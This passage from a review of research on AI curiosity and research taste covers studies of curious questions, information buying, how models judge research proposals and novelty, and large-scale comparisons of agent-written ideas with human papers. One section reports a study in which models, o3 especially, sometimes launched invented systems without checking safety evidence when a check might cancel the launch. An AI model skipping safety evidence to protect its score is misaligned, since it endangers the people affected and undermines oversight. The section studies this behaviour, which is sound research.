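Conversation logs show how often models ask questions that invite someone to think further. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to sort the questions in four public collections of conversations. They counted a question as curious if it explored a gap in knowledge, a cause, an assumption or another possibility. This definition includes "What assumptions are you making?" but not "Would you like me to continue?" GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators 92% of the time about whether a question was curious.

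Only 17% to 28% of the questions in each of the four collections were curious, including the collection in which people had written the assistant's replies. These low shares don't show that models are less curious than people, because the role of an assistant may discourage such questions whoever plays it. The topics also varied between collections, and many of the models were old.

In a separate study, 50 people compared a direct answer, a routine question and a curious question as replies to the same message. They most often preferred the direct answer, but they more often chose the curious question as the one that made them want to keep thinking. If the people who rate a model's answers share that preference, tuning could teach models to ask fewer curious questions. Borah and colleagues didn't test this. A model that rarely questions its user might also still investigate a lot when working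 alone.

### Buying useless information and avoiding bad news

No published experiment seems to test directly whether agents pay for information that can't change their decision. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) comes closest. It offered models two passages with the same information at the same price, so buying both was a waste. Models made better choices when they debated the purchase beforehand, especially the weaker models. But a model might buy both passages because it fails to notice that they match, not because it is drawn to useless information. The redundant questions in Battleship are ambiguous for the same reason.

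The evidence on avoiding bad news is better. People sometimes choose not to learn facts that would oblige them to act or make a selfish choice harder to justify. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) looked for this behavior in GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 900 invented situations, such as launching a medical system, a model could check the safety evidence or launch immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150 and cancelling scored 0. Checking the evidence usually deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points.

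When the evidence was a named report, Opus checked it in 96% of runs, Sonnet in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. All four checked more often when the possible problem was more serious, but they responded less to how likely it was. If every problem would cause a failure, a check is worth 150 points times the chance of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%. A model maximising its points would therefore check at two of the four point deductions when the chance was 10%, and at all four when it was 70%. Three of the models' checking rates rose by only 13 to 21 percentage points, while Opus nearly always checked. Minor problems may not cause failures, so this calculation exaggerates how much the rates should have changed.

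In a second experiment with 50 situations, Tafveez separated the price of the check from the consequences of knowing the result. The table gives the share of runs in which each model checked.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free check, no further duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Check costs 60 points, no further duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Free check, with a duty to fix problems that might delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |

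Although o3's result in the last row looks like avoidance of bad news, its main concern seems to have been losing the points for a launch, which can be a sensible reason not to check. When the duty remained but the threat of cancellation was gone, o3 checked 86% of the time. Tafveez also found almost no explanations in which a model chose ignorance to escape responsibility, though stated reasons were an unreliable guide. For example, models often mentioned the probability of a problem even though changing it had little effect on what they did.

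These models showed little of the avoidance that Tafveez was looking for, with the possible exception of o3. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how people would have behaved with the same payoffs. It also can't examine the dread that may lead a patient to skip a medical test.

### The missing experiment

Economists have already developed much of the method that a direct test would need. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), people could buy clues whose value the researchers could calculate. Most people bought at least one clue that was right only 55% of the time, although it cost more than it was worth. When clues were right 73% of the time, 81% of people bought fewer than the optimal three. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) isolates curiosity more directly by measuring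 what people will pay for information when they have no chance of admission.

An experiment on agents could combine these ideas with the earlier choice between option A and option B, where B has two equally likely results. The player can pay to learn B's result before choosing, and receives the points at the end either way.

| Option A | Option B | Value of learning B's result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 50 | Gain 80 or 10 | 15 |
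| Gain 5 | Gain 80 or 10 | 0 |
| Gain 5 | Gain 50 or 40 | 0 |
| Lose 85 | Lose 80 or 10 | 0 |
| Lose 50 | Lose 80 or 10 | 15 |

In the middle three rows, B is better whatever its result, so paying for information is a waste. An agent that paid equally often in all three might just have a habit of gathering information. Paying more in the second row than in the third would match people's greater curiosity when the possible outcomes are further apart. Paying less in the fourth row than in the second would match their greater curiosity about gains. An agent that avoids useful bad news would pay a price of 5 in the first row but refuse it in the last.

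People and agents should both play, and experimenters should tell them that only the final points count. Afterwards, experimenters should ask each player what it would choose after each possible result. This would distinguish players who want answers they know are useless from players who don't realize the answers are useless.

Current models were probably trained on many puzzles like this and may reproduce the textbook answer. Amayuelas and colleagues raise a related concern that researchers could mistake a model's prior knowledge for something it learned during a task. The choice should therefore be part of a longer task, such as picking a supplier when the agent can consult a paid database. Repeating the task on versions of one model with different training would test whether any bias was inherited.

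## Tests of how models judge and choose research questions

Nobody can calculate the value of most research questions, so researchers have tested research taste by comparing models' choices with what authors planned to do next, what experts preferred, or what happened when someone ran the experiments. The standard used largely determines whether a test can tell good judgement from a bias that models share with people.

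Suppose experts always prefer the more interesting of two proposals, and the more interesting proposal is also the more valuable one in 70 of 100 pairs. If the experts' preferences are the answer key, a model that always picks the more interesting proposal scores 100%, while a model that always picks the more valuable one scores 70%. A low score could therefore mean that a model's judgement is either worse or better than the experts'.

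Citations have the same problem, since they partly measure how interesting or visible a paper is. Trehan and Chopra mention a 2025 attempt to measure taste by whether models favoured papers that later collected citations quickly. A model could do well on such a test by predicting what will become fashionable.

### Choosing a project's next step

Trehan and Chopra took 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 recent papers and judged the models' choices against the authors' plans. Each model read the project's goal and its results so far before choosing, and it saw every pair in both orders because models sometimes favour an option for its position.

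| Model | Authors' step both times | Other step both times | Choice changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
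| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Random choice | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

People who tried 23 of the pairs agreed with the authors 61% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, while the models saw both, so this figure can't be compared directly with the table. When a model's choice changes with the order, it picks the authors' step in one of the two orders, so that pair can be counted as half. Counted this way, the models chose the authors' step between 55% and 76% of the time, a range that includes the people's 61%. The comparison is rough because the people saw so few pairs and most of these people were not senior researchers.

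When the models consistently preferred the other step to the authors' own, they often chose scaling and generalisation, which means testing an existing method on larger models, new settings or harder conditions. There were 169 of these disagreements across the eight models. In 47 of them, a model chose scaling or generalisation over another kind of step, and in only 9 did it do the reverse. One pair concerned an efficient way of adapting a language model to new tasks. The authors wanted to build the method into existing software, but GPT-5.2 Pro called that engineering and chose to test whether the method generalised. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the authors, on the grounds that deployment would show the method was useful in practice.

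Trehan and Chopra didn't adjust for how often each kind of step was on offer, so the counts don't prove that models generally prefer scaling. But the disagreements weren't just noise. At least four models consistently preferred the other step in the same 24 pairs, and 67% to 81% of the disagreements remained after changes to the instructions, such as leaving out the research goal.

Models might know what the authors would choose and still prefer something else. To check this, Trehan and Chopra asked seven of the models to predict the authors' choice in the pairs where the models had disagreed with it. The models switched consistently to the authors' step in only 7% of these cases, so in most cases they seem not to have known the authors' preference. GPT-5.2 Pro switched in 21%, so it may sometimes have known the authors' preference without sharing it.

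Agreement with the authors' choices could reflect good judgement or a shared bias. Authors may recommend a step because they have the equipment for it, or list one they are happy to leave to others. For one pair, all five people who answered preferred the step the authors hadn't recommended. Checking whether people and models reject the authors' recommendations in the same pairs would be more informative, because it would at least show whether they share preferences. Finding out whether those preferences are mistaken would still require someone to carry out both steps.

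### Predicting what experts prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert preference as the standard for AI safety research, which aims to understand and prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 motivating questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody had designed a test for. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

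Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals where a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

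Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and every other model's results were consistent with guessing. Changing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its motivating question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies it got only about a quarter of those 18 right.

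That last mistake looks more like a product of training models to follow instructions than a bias copied from people. It could lead an agent that sets its own agenda to choose the project that best matches the wording of its instructions over one that would help more.

The low scores suggest that these models hadn't picked up the researchers' taste, but they don't show that the models judged badly. Keeping the pairs on which researchers agree removes noise but keeps any bias they share. Some of their disagreements had no factual answer. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in another 23% they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise. All ten researchers came from two organisations, so other safety researchers might have produced a different answer key.

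*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) provides better evidence of bias in expert preferences, from a much larger survey. In it, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Both preferences could be sensible, because scientists know their own topics best and false ideas waste time. But a model that favoured whatever its user already worked on would score well against these ratings even if it could not tell which ideas were valuable.

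Models can learn such preferences through training. A reward model trained on the scientists' ratings predicted them up to 27% better than leading models did, and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. It probably also learned the scientists' preference for familiar ideas.

Evans also reports that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that something has no effect, while people did so more freely. Testing a null hypothesis can be very valuable. For example, a hospital that learns an expensive treatment does nothing can stop paying for it. Journals favour positive results, so the models may have exaggerated a bias in the papers they were trained on. They may also have interpreted a request for ideas as a request for possible effects.

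### Better designs, less valued questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model tried 15 times after reading summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder, Hall's former doctoral adviser. Hall and Myers judged each proposal's method separately from the importance of its question, because a proposal can have a good method and a question that hardly matters.

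PhD students and language models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which proposal would teach them more about an important question if nobody knew the answers yet.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Older models often suggested comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states may differ in many other ways. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 did better than Snyder on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or a rule change creates otherwise similar groups.

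The models mostly didn't beat Snyder on the value of their questions. But the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better, so this result is much less certain than the one about designs. Hall and Myers say that models may not yet have learned what makes political research important, or that the quality of a political question may not be a meaningful target. They suggest that people might value a question partly because a person came up with it. The graders weren't told who wrote each question, so this explanation doesn't fit well unless they could tell from the writing.

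Snyder's questions also had an advantage because they came from his highly cited papers, which are among his most successful, while the models' proposals were ordinary attempts. Those papers may have influenced what later political scientists, including the students who did the grading, consider important, so a question could seem valuable because the field went on to study it.

The standard was again expert preference, which can't separate judgement from shared taste. This matters less for research designs, because statisticians can explain why a natural experiment usually gives better evidence than a simple comparison between states, but they have no similar argument for why one question about Congress is worth more than another.

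### Topics and phrases that raise a score

Tests with pairs of proposals are usually too small to show which topics a model favours. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals for originality, rigour and significance. He then split the articles at the median score and looked for words that were more common in one half. The table gives some results for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored each article five times from its title and abstract.

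| Word in the title or abstract | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| gene | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| mice | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| novel | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

In general, research on molecules and cells scored well and research on people scored badly. Differences between journals don't fully explain this, because several of the same patterns appeared within individual journals. The other model, Gemma 3 27B, had similar preferences overall but gave relatively higher scores to machine learning and lower ones to viruses. Their scores for those topics can't both be right, so at least one model must be biased.

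No experts scored the same articles, so the study has no external standard for judging whether the preferences the models share are biases. Like the models, experts tend to give lower scores to studies of patients, surveys and education. The models may have copied this human preference, or such studies may be weaker on average, in which case experts and models are both right to score them lower.

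Thelwall cites an earlier study that provides a partial check. It compared ChatGPT-4o mini's scores for clinical medicine articles with the average quality ratings of the authors' departments. Relative to those ratings, the model favoured theoretical biology over studies of patients. If that holds for current models, they may exaggerate the experts' preference. But a department's average is a crude measure of any one article's quality, since the same department can produce both excellent and mediocre work.

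If agents used such scores to choose projects, low scores for research on people could lead them to pass over useful studies. A survey that finds out why patients stop taking a drug can change what a clinic does next month, but it may get a low mark for originality because its method is standard.

The score a model gives a paper may also depend on how the abstract describes the work. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched for 282 phrases that claim novelty in the abstracts of 99,245 articles from the UK's national assessment of university research. ChatGPT gave higher scores to abstracts with these phrases in all four broad subject groups. In 30 of 34 fields, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour.

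Papers that claim to be new may be more original on average, so this doesn't prove that the phrases raised the scores. But articles with these claims also tended to rank better under ChatGPT than under departments' average ratings, which suggests that the model may give the claims too much weight. Researchers could test this by adding and removing the phrases in otherwise identical abstracts. The effect could matter more for an agent that scores its own ideas, since it also writes the descriptions it scores.

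### Unstable judgements of novelty

Many systems that generate research ideas use a language model to judge which ideas are new. Fujimura's agent, for example, used novelty as one of its scores for choosing a question. Agents that filter ideas this way need judgements that don't depend on small changes in the instructions.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI and several partners, tested six models as judges of novelty. It based its standard on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. An idea counted as novel if most of its paper's reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was among the best rated in its area. The less novel ideas came either from papers with the opposite reviews or from an older model given only a topic and a request for a new idea.

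One instruction told the judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not. Another left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. On pairs that included a model's idea, switching to the second instruction cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%, with ties counted as failures. Its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. On pairs of human ideas, the same switch cut Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7.

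Mentioning the reviewers may have led the judges to predict what people would think. If so, they could recognise human taste but did not apply it when asked for their own verdict. But the first instruction also stated that exactly one of the ideas was novel, which may have made the task easier.

The usual remedies helped little. Switching from high to low reasoning effort lowered scores by at most 7 points, and some judges did better with less reasoning. Showing a judge related papers helped some models by up to 16 points but could also mislead them. One judge correctly called an idea novel, but after reading papers that each contained half of it, the judge dismissed it as a combination of existing parts. Two systems built to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

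Other results are more encouraging. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, reports that one specialised checker was 81% accurate, but on only 32 ideas. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2026) describes a system that works through related papers in set steps. On 182 conference submissions, it agreed with reviewers' conclusions about novelty 75.3% of the time. These tests used different ideas and standards, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Sternlicht and colleagues. The ideas in the 182 submissions also all came from people, and judges that do well on human ideas can do badly on ideas from models.

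Models also struggle to recognise ideas that are especially new or stale. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested them on 1,381 expert-written ideas, each with a human novelty rating from 1 to 5. The models rated most ideas 3 or 4 and almost never identified those at either extreme. An agent that used such ratings to choose among its own ideas would mostly be comparing ideas with similar scores.

Reviewers' opinions can't separate real novelty from a shared sense of what sounds new. The instability is a problem whatever the right answers are, because opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be correct. It also makes inheritance harder to study. If one sentence can reverse most of a model's verdicts, an experiment with a single set of instructions may measure the effect of those instructions rather than a lasting preference. Trehan and Chopra found steadier preferences, but they too tested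 only a few versions of the instructions.

### Experiments on a fixed problem

Measured results are a stronger standard. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each model or expert described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran them on one graphics processor (GPU) and reported the results. This limited the effect of programming skill on the comparison.

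Each attempt could use up to 40 GPU hours, and its final score came from test data that the model or expert never saw. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt for comparison. They then calculated

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{GPU hours the model needed to reach the same score}}$$

If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' had doubled about every 14.6 months.

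Scoring a model on test data, unlike scoring it by expert opinion, gives it no credit for sharing people's tastes. A model that runs a fascinating experiment but learns nothing useful from it has wasted part of its 40 hours. The test can therefore separate good judgement from a bias shared with people, but only within each problem. People chose the problems and decided what counted as a good score, so the test wouldn't reveal a bias in those choices.

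The multiplier can also hide a bias that slows models and experts equally. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how original their methods were. None contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, most of which combined published methods. This could reflect a shared reluctance to try something new, or new methods may not be worth trying with only 40 hours. Deciding between these explanations would require trying a new method and measuring how well it did.

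The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than random variation. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. People often fail to check their own successes, but the strongest experts here checked theirs.

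### Why good experiments don't show a good choice of problem

A model can choose experiments efficiently and still work on the wrong problem. Suppose an expert takes 40 GPU hours to solve a problem worth 100. An agent with a multiplier of 2.3 solves equally hard problems in about 17 hours each, but chooses ones worth only 10. In 40 hours it produces 2.3 × 10 = 23, less than a quarter of the expert's 100.

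The two choices also differ in how much feedback they provide. In *TasteVal*, scoring usually took less than ten minutes, so a model could try an idea, see that it had failed and try another. Someone who chooses a problem may not learn whether it was worth solving until years after the project ends, and rarely finds out what would have happened with a different one.

To test the effect of less clear feedback, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and stopped reporting scores for four of the problems. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four problems are too few to be sure that the drop is real. The experts had also worked with the scores visible, so the lower figures probably understate how the models would compare with experts under the same conditions. Still, the result suggests that some of the models' advantage depends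 on having a clear target. Choosing a problem includes deciding what is worth achieving, which takes more than guessing how someone will score the answer.

But a model that chooses experiments well is arguably already choosing some questions well, because each experiment answers a small question. It also has to predict which approaches will work, which helps in choosing problems, since even an important problem may be a poor choice if nobody can make progress on it. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a simple guess and the best possible accuracy.

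Predicting that a project will succeed helps with only part of the choice, because it doesn't show who would benefit from that success. In the political-science test, models showed a similar gap, doing better on designs than on questions, although the graders' disagreement makes that weaker evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn state that their test doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

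Experimenters could test how well a model chooses research questions by comparing the results of research on the questions it picks and the ones it rejects, but this would be expensive. They would give the model several problems, let it choose one, and then pay for work on all of them. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a useful result, such as money saved or patients helped, and wait long enough to measure it. People would also have to choose from the same list. If people and models both passed over the same useful but dull problems, that would be evidence of a shared bias.

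## What agents propose and pursue at scale

No experiment of that kind seems to exist yet, but researchers have compared large collections of agents' proposals and papers with work by people. A few dozen pairs of proposals are too few to show how agents spread their effort across a field. A large collection can show this, though judging whether agents spread their effort well requires other evidence.

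### Ideas that start from the same papers

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) analysed 219,655 research ideas from agents in 155 research areas, such as offshore wind power and the treatment of pancreatic cancer. An agent started each idea from the titles and abstracts of five related papers. Tang and Yang ran five language models in five frameworks, which are programs that lead a model through a series of steps. In the simplest framework, the model proposed an idea in a single reply. In the other four, it could search for more papers, and it revised its idea, developed it in stages, discussed it with other agents or held a tournament between rival ideas.

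Tang and Yang turned each idea and paper into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. They measured the distance between two texts *a* and *b* as

$$d(a,b)=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it grows as the subjects of the texts diverge. Tang and Yang then compared the ideas with human papers on four measures:

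- Breadth is the average distance between two ideas in the same research area.
- Distance from the starting papers is how far an idea lies from the average of its five papers.
- Frontier coverage is the share of a field's most common keywords in the following year that appear somewhere in the agents' ideas.
- Potential impact is the average citation score of the 20 human papers closest to an idea.

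| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers | Human papers in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | The starting papers |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers that cite at least one starting paper |
| Frontier coverage | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers that cite at least one starting paper |
| Potential impact | 0.387 | 0.492 | Later papers that cite at least one starting paper |

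The agents' ideas were less varied than the human papers in all 12 scientific fields except mathematics. Mixing models didn't close the gap, since ideas from different models in the same area were only 0.570 apart on average. It is unclear whether better models will help. Evans found that reasoning models explored a wider range of hypotheses than models without reasoning, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4, probably the most capable of Tang and Yang's five models, had the lowest breadth, at 0.518.

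The gap in distance from the starting papers is harder to interpret. A person can cite one of the five papers in passing and write about something else, while the agents had instructions to build on the papers they were given. An idea that combines five papers will usually lie close to their average. The single-reply framework, which had only the starting papers to work from, produced ideas 0.265 away from them, compared with 0.313 to 0.382 for the frameworks that could search. So part of the narrowness probably comes from what the agents had just read. A fairer comparison would give people the same five abstracts and instructions.

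The impact measure is the weakest of the four. Tang and Yang scored human papers by their own citations but scored the agents' ideas by citations to nearby papers. When they applied the second method to human papers, the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' own citations. The agents' overall score of 0.387 is also lower than every individual framework's score (0.411 to 0.427), although an overall average would normally fall within that range.

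Tang and Yang also had a language model separate each idea's research question from its methods. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% used a new method. The agents mostly kept existing questions and changed the methods. Human researchers may do the same, since much ordinary research applies a new method to an old question, but this part of the analysis covered only the agents' ideas.

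These results do not strongly suggest an inherited preference for popular or surprising subjects. Agents that copied people's preference for popular topics should cover popular keywords well and make proposals close to highly cited papers, but the agents did worse than people on both measures. This is only weak evidence against copying, because topics that were popular in the training text may not be popular a year later. The agents were also told to propose novel ideas, in one case an idea "unlike anything seen before", which would have encouraged any strong preference for novelty.

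A tendency to stay close to the prompt seems a better explanation. The models that judged safety proposals for Baig and colleagues similarly gave too much weight to how well a proposal fitted the question they were given.

### Proposals and the papers people went on to write

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by agents with 11,566 papers that people published between January and August 2026. The agents could search only papers from before 2026. The proposals and published papers covered the same four areas of AI research: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which predict how an environment will change.

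The citation overlap between two texts is the number of works both cite divided by the number of works either cites. If two papers cite 30 works each and share 10, together they cite 50 different works, so their overlap is 10/50 = 0.2. The final score is high only if most proposals closely match a human paper and most human papers closely match a proposal.

To compare ideas, a language model summarised the problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution in each human paper and each proposal. An LLM judge then checked which of these parts in each human paper matched one of the most similar proposals. Matches on parts that human papers rarely share, such as the research plan, counted for more.

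People working in the same area don't match each other perfectly either, so Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against one another. The agents reached about 26% of this human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level for ideas was only 10.5% to 13.9%, so the agents' average was about 2%. The collections of human papers were much larger than the usual group of 300 proposals, which makes a close match easier to find. But the agents still fell well short when Zhong and colleagues generated as many proposals as there were papers.

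A low score could reflect outdated information rather than poor taste. Researchers writing in 2026 could react to that year's new models and results, while the agents' library stopped at the end of 2025. However, four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the papers. These four matched fewer human ideas than the two older models, at 14% of the human level compared with 26%.

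The agents matched the problems in human papers more often than the approaches. In automated research, Llama 4 Scout with an assigned topic matched the problem of 5.3% of human papers and the approach of 1.6%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 3.4% and 0.4%. People also match each other more often on problems (19.1%) than on approaches (4.5%), because an approach is more specific. Relative to these human rates, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closer on problems than on approaches, while Llama 4 Scout came slightly closer on approaches.

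Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble turning research directions into concrete approaches than finding the directions that people work on. This conclusion fits the agents that were given a topic better than those that chose one. The table shows how many different tasks and methods appeared in human papers on automated research and in an equal number of DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposals on the same topic.

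| Source | Tasks | Methods | Combinations of task and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Agents that knew only the area | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Agents that also saw how common each direction was | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Agents with an assigned topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Agents with an assigned topic and access to earlier proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

Agents that chose their tasks freely covered 36 tasks, compared with 200 for people. Showing agents which directions were already crowded barely changed their coverage. These counts are more informative than the overall matching score about what agents investigate when nobody assigns a topic, but they come from one model in one area.

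Even this concentration may not be a human bias. If one question is clearly the best available and 300 agents choose without seeing each other's choices, each agent is right to choose it, but most of their work will be redundant. Human researchers avoid some of this duplication because they read each other's papers and need to publish something different. They also have different training and experience, whereas all the agents in the table ran on the same model. One person who had to write more than a thousand proposals would probably repeat themselves too. Training may also have amplified common topics, but the counts can't separate that from these other causes.

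An agent whose ideas match human papers may still choose poorly, since people may have passed over better questions. In Zhong and colleagues' results, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave it the lowest ratings.

To test whether unusual proposals were overlooked opportunities, eleven people with reviewing experience rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a counterpart in the other. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

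| Score | Matched papers | Matched proposals | Unmatched papers | Unmatched proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 53.5 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 46.6 |
| Overall rating | 50.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 37.9 |

Reviewers thought the unmatched proposals would contribute about as much as the matched ones but were less likely to succeed. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not missed opportunities. The scores support a narrower conclusion, because a low chance of success reduces a project's expected value but isn't evidence that the question was a poor one.

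The comparison with human papers is less reliable. Papers usually come from projects that worked well enough to write up, while the proposals were untested. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, compared with 39% of the papers, so they may have marked some down because they suspected AI wrote them. The test left out the strongest models of 2026, and results varied a lot between the models tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 16 proposals scored 63.5 for contribution, above the human average of 54.0.

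### Papers in crowded areas

Proposals alone don't show how well the agents' finished research turns out. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich has agents write complete economics papers from public data. These papers compete in a tournament against each other and against human-written papers from leading journals. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) uses 981 of the AI papers and 41 of the human ones to test whether papers in crowded areas of economics do better.

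Zampa measured crowding by comparing each paper's abstract with about 1.67 million abstracts from the economics literature. For the 100 most similar abstracts, with similarities *s*₁ to *s*₁₀₀, the crowding score is

$$S=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\exp\!\left(\frac{s_j-1}{\tau}\right)$$

A smaller *τ* gives more weight to very close neighbours. When *τ* is 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum, and one with a similarity of 0.7 adds only 0.05.

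Zampa then compared crowding with each paper's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, as in chess. Among AI papers, one standard deviation more crowding was associated with 45 more Elo points (95% interval 6.9 to 83.1). Under the standard Elo formula, a 45-point lead gives a 56% chance of winning. This difference is small compared with the 480-point gap between the average human paper and the average AI paper, which gives the human paper a 94% chance of winning.

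For human papers, the same increase in crowding went with only 10.8 more points. But the interval ran from −34.3 to 56.0, so an effect as large as the one for AI papers is still possible. Zampa compared the two groups directly and found a clear difference on a second, more conservative rating, but not on Elo.

The judge, a language model called Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, could have caused the pattern. It decided every match and may have rated papers on familiar topics higher, even though its instructions were to reward novel questions that challenge conventional wisdom. Zampa argues that such a preference should also have helped human papers in crowded areas, and that the agents therefore probably write better papers where they have more earlier work to draw on.

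The small number of human papers weakens that argument, and so does the way they were selected. All 41 came from leading journals, which may accept a paper on an unusual topic only if it is especially good. This filter, which the AI papers did not go through, could hide an advantage for familiar topics among human papers, whether that advantage came from the judge or from the writing. Zampa suggests including weaker and rejected human papers and using human judges, which would address both problems.

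If agents do better work in crowded areas, choosing those areas can be sensible. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of answering a crowded question worth 10 and a 40% chance of answering a neglected question worth 12. The expected values are 6 and 4.8, so the agent should choose the crowded question. This assumes that the tenth paper on the question is worth as much as the first. The choice would also be wrong if a high tournament score overstated the agent's chance of answering the crowded question.

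### A community of agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, describes a research community that 936 agents from 35 laboratories ran for twelve weeks in 2026. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. According to Maier's summary, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), the people who ran the laboratories set the research topics, hardware and budgets. The mix of subjects is therefore mainly evidence of what people chose. In Fujimura's experiment, the agent chose its own subjects, but it produced only five papers.

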